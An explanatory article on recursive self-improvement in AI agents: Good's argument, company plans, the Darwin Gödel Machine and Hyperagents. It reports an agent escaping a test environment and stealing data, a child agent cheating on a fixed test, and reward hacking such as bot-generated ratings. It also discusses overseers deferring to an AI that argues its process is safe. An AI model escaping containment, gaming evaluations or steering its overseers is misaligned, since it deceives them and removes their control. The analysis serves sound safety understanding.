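# Recursive self-improvement and long-horizon autonomy in AI agents: what the proposed architectures would require

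## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does it need agents that work for long periods?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes lasting changes to itself that also make it better at making further changes. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the late 1950s, and for decades mostly theorists studied it. AI companies now treat it as something they might build. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company hands a growing share of AI development to its Claude models. They argue that this trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs and develops its successor without people.

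### The parts of an agent

A program that repairs software is a convenient example because repairing software is also a large part of building AI. SWE-bench, a standard test of such programs, gives the program a real bug report and the open-source codebase it concerns. The program must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests.

The core of the program is a model, a trained neural network whose behaviour depends on a vast set of learned numbers called its weights. Here it is a large language model, which only turns text into more text and cannot open a file or run a test on its own. Ordinary code around the model gives it the bug report and the relevant files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stores notes. This code, with its prompts, tools and memory, is the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The model and scaffold together make an agent,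 which takes a series of actions towards a goal. The project's tests serve as the evaluator, which determines whether a change stays.

### Retrying, improving, and improving the improver

Suppose the agent's first fix fails the tests, so it reads the error message and writes a second version, which passes. The codebase has improved but the agent hasn't, and it may well make the same mistake on a similar bug tomorrow. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that keeping a repaired piece of work counts as improving the agent only if the repair also changes something the agent will reuse, such as its weights or a part of its scaffold.

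Suppose a review of a hundred repairs shows that the agent often edits the wrong file, and the system responds by adding a search tool to its own scaffold. The tool stays in place and later repairs go better, so the agent has improved in a lasting way. But the procedure that reviewed the repairs and wrote the tool has not changed, so it will handle the next hundred repairs no better than it handled the last.

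That procedure is the improver, the part of the system that proposes and writes changes to the agent. Liu and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include testing and selecting changes. Suppose the improver used to look only at the final error message of each failed repair, and a revision makes it compare failed repairs with successful ones, step by step. If it then finds better tools to add, one lasting change has improved the changes that follow, which makes this last case the only recursive one.

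*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) puts the difference in one line of notation:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Imp<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the complete state of the system at step t, and Imp<sub>t</sub> is the mechanism that turns this state into the next one. In ordinary self-improvement, the mechanism stays fixed while the rest of the system changes. Self-improvement is recursive when the mechanism is part of x<sub>t</sub>, so that a step can replace it with a new version, which carries out the next step.

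Several recent surveys use much the same test for recursive self-improvement. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the test is whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced. The second attempt at the bug fails this test because the agent retains nothing. Whether the search tool passes depends on what maintains the agent. If a separate improver with its own code does, the tool doesn't affect the next improvement. But if the coding agent edits its own scaffold, a better way of searching code may also help with its next self-edit, because the scaffold is itself a codebase. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats a real system of this kind, A Self-Improving Coding Agent, as borderline for the same reason. The agent revises its own orchestration code and its benchmark scores rise, but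 whether this is recursive depends on how the revisions affect later updates.

A change could also pass this test while making the improvement process worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, rules this out for one of its grades by requiring the revised process to produce larger later gains from the same starting point, with the same resources and on independent tests. For the coding agent, that would mean giving the old and new improvers identical copies of the agent and equal computing budgets, then comparing which produces the better bug-fixer.

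### Good's argument and the seed AI

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. The most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity, and concludes that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations stop there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) shows that the sentence continues with the proviso that the machine be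 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
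4. Each better machine is also a correspondingly better designer, so the step repeats.
5. Nothing prevents the machines from using this ability.
6. Therefore a series of ever more capable machines will follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) spells out the fourth and fifth premises, which Good did not. He calls the fourth the "proportionality thesis" and treats it as the most crucial assumption. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, with a 10% gain in one generation leading to 5% in the next and 2.5% after that, or if the more intelligent system is not the better designer. The last problem has appeared in practice, where Niu and colleagues note that the best agent at a given moment does not necessarily produce the strongest descendants. The fifth premise could fail because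 of a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention, and Chalmers was inclined to see such obstacles as the most serious.

Companies today are trying to make a narrower version of the first premise true, in which a machine surpasses people at building AI but not necessarily at everything else. Chalmers had already shown that the argument still works if intelligence is replaced by any capacity that brings a proportionate ability to create systems with more of that capacity. He listed programming ability as one candidate. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) odds of better than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, the proportionality thesis would remain unproven. Whether progress would speed up depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find, and companies do not control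 that.

Good's story begins with a machine already far beyond human ability. Later researchers looked for more modest starting points. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could modify and test, including the rules for modifying rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile.

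Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "seed AI" for the starting point of such a process. An Alignment Forum entry describes it as a general AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human intervention. A seed AI must be able to keep improving, but Chalmers observes that in principle the process could begin well below human level. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later recast Good's thesis as a question about returns, asking how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its gains to improve itself.

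### What the "self" refers to

In the seed AI picture, one program edits its own source code. Today's agents do not fit this picture well, because most of a language model's abilities are in its weights, which nobody can edit line by line like source code. Researchers and companies therefore use "self" to mean at least three different things.

Self-improvement can mean changing the scaffold, as with the search tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that test well, also works at this level. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. The underlying model usually stays the same, so a rising score may show only that the system has learned to use it better.

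A system can also improve itself by changing its model's weights. It might collect its successful repairs and train the model on them, so that the model keeps the skill on tasks without the old scaffold. Ren and colleagues call this route slower but more stable. Like a scaffold change, it isn't necessarily recursive, because the model can get better at fixing bugs while the training procedure, which people wrote, stays the same.

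In the widest sense, the "self" in self-improvement is a company's whole research process, including its staff, agents, automated tests and computers. The company's current models help build the next model, which then helps build the one after, without any single system having to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets I. J. Good as describing a feedback process in technological development that doesn't have to involve a program rewriting its own code.

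We can learn little about one of these selves from evidence about another. An agent that doubles its benchmark score by rewriting its scaffold might still be unable to assemble training data or keep a large training run going for weeks. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, but this could be true even if no Claude agent had ever altered its own scaffold or weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds two cautions that apply at company scale: greater AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and a better component does not necessarily make the whole better at research.

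### Broad and narrow definitions

The published definitions differ in the same way. Axios applies the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, which current systems already do. Anthropic reserves it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. Under the surveys' definitions, the system that makes the improvements must itself change.

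The surveys' definition is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect and broader in another. A small agent that rewrites its own improver, and so gets better at improving itself on a single coding benchmark, meets the surveys' definition though it is nowhere near designing a successor. A system that built one successor unaided would meet Anthropic's definition even if that successor were no better at building the next. A company that says recursive self-improvement has not arrived may therefore agree on all the facts with a research paper that says it has.

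The five-level scale in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* helps to keep such claims apart:

| Level | What the system does | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Runs in a fixed form | Every change |
| 2. Assisted | Proposes changes or diagnoses faults | Validating and applying changes of substance |
| 3. Programmatic | Proposes, applies and validates changes to its working parts | The improvement mechanism, unless it is simply fixed |
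| 4. Bounded recursive | Also rewrites its improvement mechanism, within a limited domain | The choice of domain |
| 5. General recursive | Does the same across broad and changing domains | No part of the improvement cycle |

On this scale, a company is still near level 2 if its agents write most of the code but people review it and decide what to try next, no matter how fast the work goes.

### Why the loop needs long-horizon autonomy

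Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, over a long period, without human correction. The work involved in recursive self-improvement requires this ability, although the definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't mention it.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* divides one cycle of improvement into four stages: diagnose what holds the system back, propose changes, evaluate them, and integrate the ones that pass. For the bug-fixing agent, a cycle might take an afternoon. For a new model, each stage takes weeks. Somebody has to choose an experiment, write the code, start a training run, find out why it crashed, restart it, wait, interpret the result and choose again. Favaro and Clark describe day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents one open problem in AI safety,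 and they spent 800 cumulative hours on it. People had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

If a person must approve each step, waiting for approval soon limits how fast the work can go. Suppose a cycle has sixty steps, each taking the agent ten minutes, and a colleague takes two hours to respond to each request for approval. The agent works for 10 hours and waits for 120, so even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the cycle by less than 8%. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered this problem, as human code review became a bottleneck once agents began to produce more code.

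A fixed outer program can avoid the need for long runs by restarting a coding agent for every round, running the tests and keeping the best version. But people have to decide in advance what counts as a round, what to measure and when to stop, and the system cannot revise those decisions. The more of them it takes over, the longer it has to stay on track by itself. It also loses the corrections a person would have made, so misreading an early experiment can misdirect every experiment chosen after it.

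## What do the companies pursuing it propose to build?

Companies pursuing recursive self-improvement are taking different approaches. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, wants to build an automated AI researcher that can eventually rebuild every part of itself. Weco AI has one research agent rewrite another. OpenAI and Anthropic are handing their researchers' work to agents, one kind of task at a time. Much of this has not been achieved yet, and the companies have published more about their goals than their designs.

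### Recursive's automated researcher

Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, as Brandom (2026) reported in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, previously founded the AI search company You.com. His co-founders include Tim Rocktäschel, who led the open-endedness and self-improvement teams at Google DeepMind, and Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia.

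Socher told Brandom that the company wants to automate the ideation, implementation and validation of research ideas. Suppose an agent keeps losing track of its instructions halfway through long tasks. The automated researcher would have to notice this and guess at a cause, perhaps that the model saw too few long examples in training. It would then write a program to generate longer examples, train a small model on them, and test whether the new model keeps track of its instructions better. Socher described the same three steps in a July talk to engineers, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026). According to his slides, the system also checks its results for variance, meaning gains that come from luck, and for reward hacking, where a change raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It then uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment.

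Socher is stricter than many of his competitors about what counts as recursive self-improvement. He told Brandom that asking an AI to make something else better, whether a machine learning system or a letter, is "just improvement". In his talk, he said that recursive self-improvement requires an AI to recognise its own shortcomings, have full access to everything that produced it, from the first round of training to the scaffold, and update all of this in its next version. His company's first public results do not meet that standard, because its system improved small training programs and processor code that were not parts of itself. He called the results an important milestone but "not actual RSI".

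The surveys' test from the previous section is whether a change alters how the next change is made, while Socher's is whether the system is changing its own parts. His demand for full access brings the two tests closer, because the system can then also rewrite the procedure that makes the changes.

Recursive plans to automate AI research first and then apply the same methods to every other science. AI research comes first because its experiments consist of code, which agents can now write. For the other sciences, Socher imagines a "Eureka machine", a swarm of agents that draws on published knowledge, scientific measurements, simulations and, when these are not enough, physical laboratories.

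Socher bases his main argument that this can work on the history of his field. Researchers in language processing once relied on linguists to specify what a program should look for in a sentence. Neural networks later learned this for themselves and did much better, and he expects the same when a learned system replaces the researchers. But replacing researchers is harder, because those networks had a clear measure of error to train against and research as a whole has no measure as good.

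### Open-ended search

Recursive says it will reach its goal through open-ended algorithms. Open-ended search keeps producing new and varied solutions and problems instead of climbing towards one fixed target. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that the founders remain guarded about exactly how they are proceeding. The general method is public, though, and a typical version for coding agents works like this:

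1. The search begins with an archive, a stored collection that at first holds a single agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive as a parent. It favours good performers but sometimes picks a weaker, unusual one.
3. The improver writes a changed copy of the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the copy on a set of tasks.
5. The copy joins the archive if it works and adds something new, even if it does not beat the best agent so far.
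6. In fuller versions, the search also invents new tasks, slightly harder than the ones its agents can already do, and starts again from step 2.

The fifth step is meant to keep the search from getting stuck. Suppose a bug-fixing agent solves 40 of 100 bugs. One variant logs everything it has tried, but the log clutters its working memory and it solves only 36. An open-ended search keeps this variant anyway, and some generations later a descendant gains a tool for searching the log and solves 50. A search that keeps only the best version would have discarded the variant, so it could have found that descendant only by adding the log and the tool at once.

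Inventing new tasks addresses a different plateau. Once an agent fixes all 100 bugs, it has nothing more to learn from them, and the evaluator can't use them to detect further improvement.

Clune and colleagues built an early example, POET, in 2019, while Clune was at Uber. The program generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. It made altered copies of existing courses, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tried walkers from one course on another. On some of the resulting courses, walkers trained only there from the start failed, and the walkers that succeeded had first learned on other courses.

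Socher told Brandom that Rocktäschel's contribution includes "rainbow teaming", in which one language model searches for many different ways to make another produce outputs it shouldn't. The second model then learns to resist these attacks, so the first has to find new ones.

Recursive bases its claim that such a process need never stop on biological and cultural evolution, which "have no ceiling". Evolution is evidence that open-ended processes can go on for a very long time, but not that they are quick. By Socher's own account, it took about three and a half billion years to get from bacteria to people. An archive also fills up with variants that lead nowhere, and each takes computing time to test. Something also has to judge which discoveries are interestingly new, which is harder to automate than checking whether a bug is gone. Recursive's first results do not settle the matter, because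 all three came from benchmarks with a fixed target, and open-ended search is supposed to go beyond such problems.

So far the company has released those results and, in December 2026, Flint, an open coding model with 40 billion weights. It has not yet built the self-improving researcher it aims to build. Clune told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance that self-improving AI will exist in two years, and a 50% chance within five. He is more cautious than Anthropic's Jack Clark, who puts the odds above 60% by the end of 2028, though they may be predicting different events.

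### One research agent improving another

Weco AI's AIDE² has a narrower aim. One research agent proposes and tests changes to another's code. Some tests are hidden, which makes it harder for the agents to tailor their changes to them. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the field, an eight-day run without human help produced seven successively better versions.

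Both agents do the same kind of work, so an improved agent could in principle take over as the improver, but Huxiu finds no proof yet that it would do that job better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing this with the like-for-like comparison of old and new improvers from the previous section, and identifying any outer search or evaluation process that stays fixed throughout.

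### Automating a laboratory's own staff

The largest AI companies already employ thousands of people to do the work Recursive wants to automate. They can hand tasks to their models as the models become good enough to do them, while people do the rest.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern works on problems that somebody else has chosen, and a supervisor judges the results. According to Huxiu, the tasks in OpenAI's internal test of progress include debugging research systems, speeding up processor code, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model.

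Anthropic describes a gradual progression instead. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises its stages: people write all the code, then chatbots help them, then agents write code on their own, and then agents delegate work to other agents. Anthropic places the present at this fourth stage. In the last stage, "closing the loop", agents design and train their successors. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic text on one part of this plan. It forecasts that Claude will "entirely by itself" discover "compute multipliers", improvements that let the company get more out of the same computing power.

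It is hard to tell when a company has achieved recursive self-improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) compares the thresholds in the laboratories' safety policies. OpenAI's highest risk level covers fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be sustained progress from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI can replace its whole research workforce at competitive cost, or if automated research sharply accelerates AI development. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to apply. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

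Companies in Asia have similar aims. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), sees recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He also warns that it creates new risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. The video company Kuaishou already uses a system called AgentX that proposes changes, writes the code and compares old and new versions on live users, according to Huxiu. Because AgentX improves Kuaishou's product, it does not count as recursive self-improvement in Socher's terms.

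Sakana AI in Tokyo is closer to Recursive. It worked with Clune's group on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent from the previous section. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, whose task is to use AI to redesign AI development. The company says Japan's tighter resources are an advantage because they push it towards adaptable designs instead of ever larger models.

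### Five levels of control

In September 2026, thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It grades them by which decisions the AI makes, as The Rundown AI explains:

- At level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- At level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
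- At level 3, it also decides what to learn next.
- At level 4, it also decides how to adapt once it is in use.
- At level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

At level 5 of this scale, people can still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* uses a different five-level scale, whose top level leaves people no part in the improvement cycle.

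The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, and put 75.4% of them at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at level 5. The scale measures what a system controls, and a small experiment can give an AI control over its improvement process without making that process any better. A paper can therefore reach the top level even though Socher says that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement. The Rundown AI adds that sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

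Applied to the companies' proposals, the definitions give roughly these placements:

| Proposal | What exists | Level now | Level intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | A research system that has improved other programs; the Flint model | 2 at most | 5 |
| Weco AI's AIDE² | One research agent that rewrites another | 2 | 5, if the improved agent becomes the improver |
| OpenAI's research intern and researcher | Agents that carry out research tasks for staff | 1 to 2 | 2 for the intern, higher for the researcher |
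| Anthropic's closed loop | Agents that write code and delegate to other agents | 1 to 2 | At least 3, and 5 if agents also redesign the process |
| Sakana AI | The Darwin Gödel Machine; a new laboratory | 2, with elements of 5 | 5 |
| Zhipu | A stated direction | – | 5 |

Sakana AI's entry is mixed because the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code it uses to make later edits, but within a search procedure that people wrote.

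### What each design needs

However different the proposals look, they depend on the same five things, though not to the same degree.

1. The improver must be able to find what holds a system back and fix it. Weco's improver only has to understand the code of a research agent, whereas Recursive's would have to work on every stage of a model's training. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

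2. The evaluator must be trustworthy, since every later version inherits its mistakes. Yang considers verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems, and warns that an open-ended algorithm may come to a halt after its first loop if the AI cannot tell good results from bad ones. Huxiu recommends keeping the evaluator out of reach of the system that it tests. That is simple enough for AIDE², but it conflicts with Socher's wish to give the AI access to everything, unless he makes an exception for the tests.

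3. The agents must work reliably over long runs. Recursive and Weco need this from the start, because their loops are supposed to run unattended. OpenAI and Anthropic can begin with shorter tasks and have people connect them, but they will need longer runs as they take those people out.

4. The search needs a great deal of computing power. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a simple trial in which he asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single prompt, and tried out improvements when he asked for them, but with so little computing power the resulting model was poor. Scale also limits how many ideas a search can test. One of Recursive's benchmarks involves training a model for about five minutes, so a single machine can test 288 variants a day. If each run took a month, the same machine would test twelve a year.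 In July 2026 Recursive agreed to a multi-year deal worth $410 million for computing power from Amazon (2026), equal to almost two-thirds of the money it had raised.

5. People must be able to stop the process and undo its changes. An archive helps, because it preserves earlier versions of an agent, and a company can keep the old weights of a model in the same way. It is much harder to undo a change to a company's whole research process once agents have written most of its code and later work depends on it. OpenAI's policy, according to The Rundown AI, is to halt development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

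### Socher's case for a safe outcome, and the replies

Recursive promises to prioritise safety. On 7 December 2026, Socher gave three reasons not to fear the company's work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

His first reason is that self-improvement has physical and human limits. Even a robot factory that builds robots would need supplies, and an AI that improves itself needs computing power. He expects the process to be gradual. Recursive also defines the rewards and environments in which its AI develops, which he thinks gives the company enough control.

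The point about supplies addresses only some of the worries. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, separates three outcomes people imagine when they think of self-improvement taking off. The AI might be a far stronger version of today's, still confined to computers. It might act directly on the physical world, with its own factories and robots. Or it might think in ways that people cannot follow at all. Supply chains would slow the second, but an AI of the first kind could do great damage by hacking alone. Lichtenberg quotes Socher himself saying on stage that AI's growing skill at hacking "is a major issue".

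Control over rewards and environments is the more important claim, and one of Socher's own examples counts against it. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the hotline and leave top ratings. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI gave out a $1,000 gift certificate for each call. The company had defined the reward in both cases. Environments can also fail to contain an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Schlak reports that nobody discovered this for several days.

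Socher's second reason is the profit motive: a company that has spent billions on an AI will turn it off if it proves misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want. Lichtenberg remarks that this assumes the AI can be turned off. It also assumes that the company would notice the misalignment. Conitzer worries that people who approve each step of a self-improvement process may stop understanding it, and let it continue because the AI argues that doing so is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If judges defer to a simple program in a field they know well, overseers will find it even harder to contradict a superhuman AI about its successor.

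The third reason is that a pause would not work. Socher argues that slowing everyone down equally keeps the leaders in front, and that other countries will not slow down until they are ahead. He may be right, but the failure of a pause would not be a reason to expect self-improvement to go well. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, Conitzer heard some participants describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead although all would be better off if nobody did. Others there rejected that description. If that description is correct, Socher's remark about other countries describes the dilemma but does not offer a solution.

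In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune acknowledges "real risks" but considers self-improving AI inevitable and likely to do far more good than harm, so he would rather help make it safe. He also thinks open-ended algorithms can make AI safer. Rainbow teaming gives this view some support, since a model that searches for many kinds of attack can find weaknesses that human testers miss. Conitzer also welcomes help from capable AI, but objects to leaving alignment entirely to it. Whoever builds an AI to do all further alignment research must get that AI right without its help, and he doubts people can do this while they cannot say which of his three outcomes to prepare for.

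## How does an agent rewrite its own code?

An agent's scaffold is a folder of ordinary program files, so an agent that can repair other people's software can also edit its own scaffold. Deciding which changes to keep is much harder. The oldest design requires a mathematical proof that a change helps. Most current designs run tests instead, and a method from November 2026 relies on a model's reading of the code.

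### Why not prove that a change helps?

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has two parts that run side by side. One works on the machine's tasks. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the machine's own program, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sets out the condition for a rewrite. In simplified form, the searcher must prove that

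u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

where u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial state, the rewards and the environment. Once the searcher has a valid proof, the new code takes over. It may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side makes this condition very demanding because a machine that keeps searching might find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher could still find. Schmidhuber showed that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, provided its axioms are consistent.

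Nobody knows how to prove that a rewrite will benefit an agent built on a language model. Suppose a rewrite gives a bug-fixing agent a new tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the benefit depends on the model's training and on the tasks, and that a tool made for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms about how billions of weights respond to the new tool and about which bugs people will report next year.

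A more general obstacle is Rice's theorem, a basic result about what computers can decide. It implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program performs well enough to count as an improvement. Proofs are still possible in particular cases, and a Gödel machine could skip the changes it cannot prove to be improvements. But if the machine contained a language model, it could prove almost none of them, so it would rarely change.

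Later designs therefore make the change first, then score the new version on a set of tasks. This is always feasible, because the tasks are limited in number and each has a time limit. But a good score on sixty bugs doesn't guarantee that the new version can fix another one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests and an archive. Its first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model stayed the same throughout, so only the scaffold could improve. Each iteration on SWE-bench followed the general pattern of open-ended search, with these specifics:

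1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted fix and the results of the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement to the agent and writes it up like a software bug report.
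3. **Write the change.** The parent receives this report as a coding task, in which the codebase to edit is its own.
4. **Test the child.** The new agent tries ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If so, it tries fifty more. An agent that solves over 40% of these sixty and ranks among the two best so far goes on to a total of 200.
5. **Store it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

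The odds in the first step come from a weight for each agent:

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Only an agent with a perfect score has no chance of being picked.

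After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The successful changes were practical. The edit tool could now show selected lines and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at each task, took earlier attempts into account and had a model choose the best. Human programmers had already built comparable agents, and the best self-modified version roughly matched the leading open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked. Part of the rise from 20% is therefore due to how basic the first agent was.

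Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the design removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad change made all later changes harder. The archive is meant to allow temporary drops in score, and the ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56.

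The third row is the most relevant to recursion because the agents being improved in that version never do the improving. The gap of ten or eleven points therefore measures what the system gained by letting better agents edit themselves. With self-editing, 51% of the child agents could still edit code, against 33% when the first agent wrote every change. But the full run cost more than twice as much as the version without self-editing or the one without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Some of the gap may come from the extra spending, although the version without self-editing levelled off early and might not have improved much with more money.

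The new scaffold also helped models that were not used in the search, though unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score rose from 19% with the first scaffold to 59.5% with the evolved one. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped other models far less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. That search had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, and most of the changes it found seem to have suited that model in particular.

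The agents could not change several parts of the machine. People wrote the rules for choosing parents, keeping the archive and testing children, as well as the instructions for the diagnosing model in step 2. An agent could therefore get better at carrying out an improvement, but it could not change how the system decided what to improve. A child can also cheat on a fixed test, as one did in a side experiment.

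### Making the improver editable

In coding, that fixed step does limited harm, because an agent that gets better at fixing software also gets better at fixing itself. Getting better at a task like writing poems does not help an agent fix itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026) tries to remove this dependence on coding. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the improver, and the improver can rewrite either. The improver's initial instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. It can read all earlier versions and their results, and it decides for itself what went wrong.

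On Polyglot, this did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The typical run over the same 80 iterations rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. But it got there without the coding-specific diagnosis that people had written for the older system, and that mattered more on two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated four-legged robot during training how well it is doing. These are the median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations:

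| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with its diagnosis step rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, first improver writes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The improvement in paper-decision scores is smaller than it looks, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and accepting nearly every paper already yields about 49%. A more useful comparison is between the improver that started from one sentence and the version that people adapted by hand. The difference between them is not statistically significant for either task.

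In the robot task, agents had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot crouch and jump, which the hand-adapted system often failed to do. The obvious formula, which rewards height, produces a robot that stands up straight and stays there.

#### Did the improver itself get better?

A rising task score cannot show whether the improver has improved, so Zhang and colleagues tested it separately. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The improver got 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during the test. By transferring the two parts of the program separately, the researchers could see which one carried the benefit:

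| Transferred from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task-solving part | 0.100 |
| The improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

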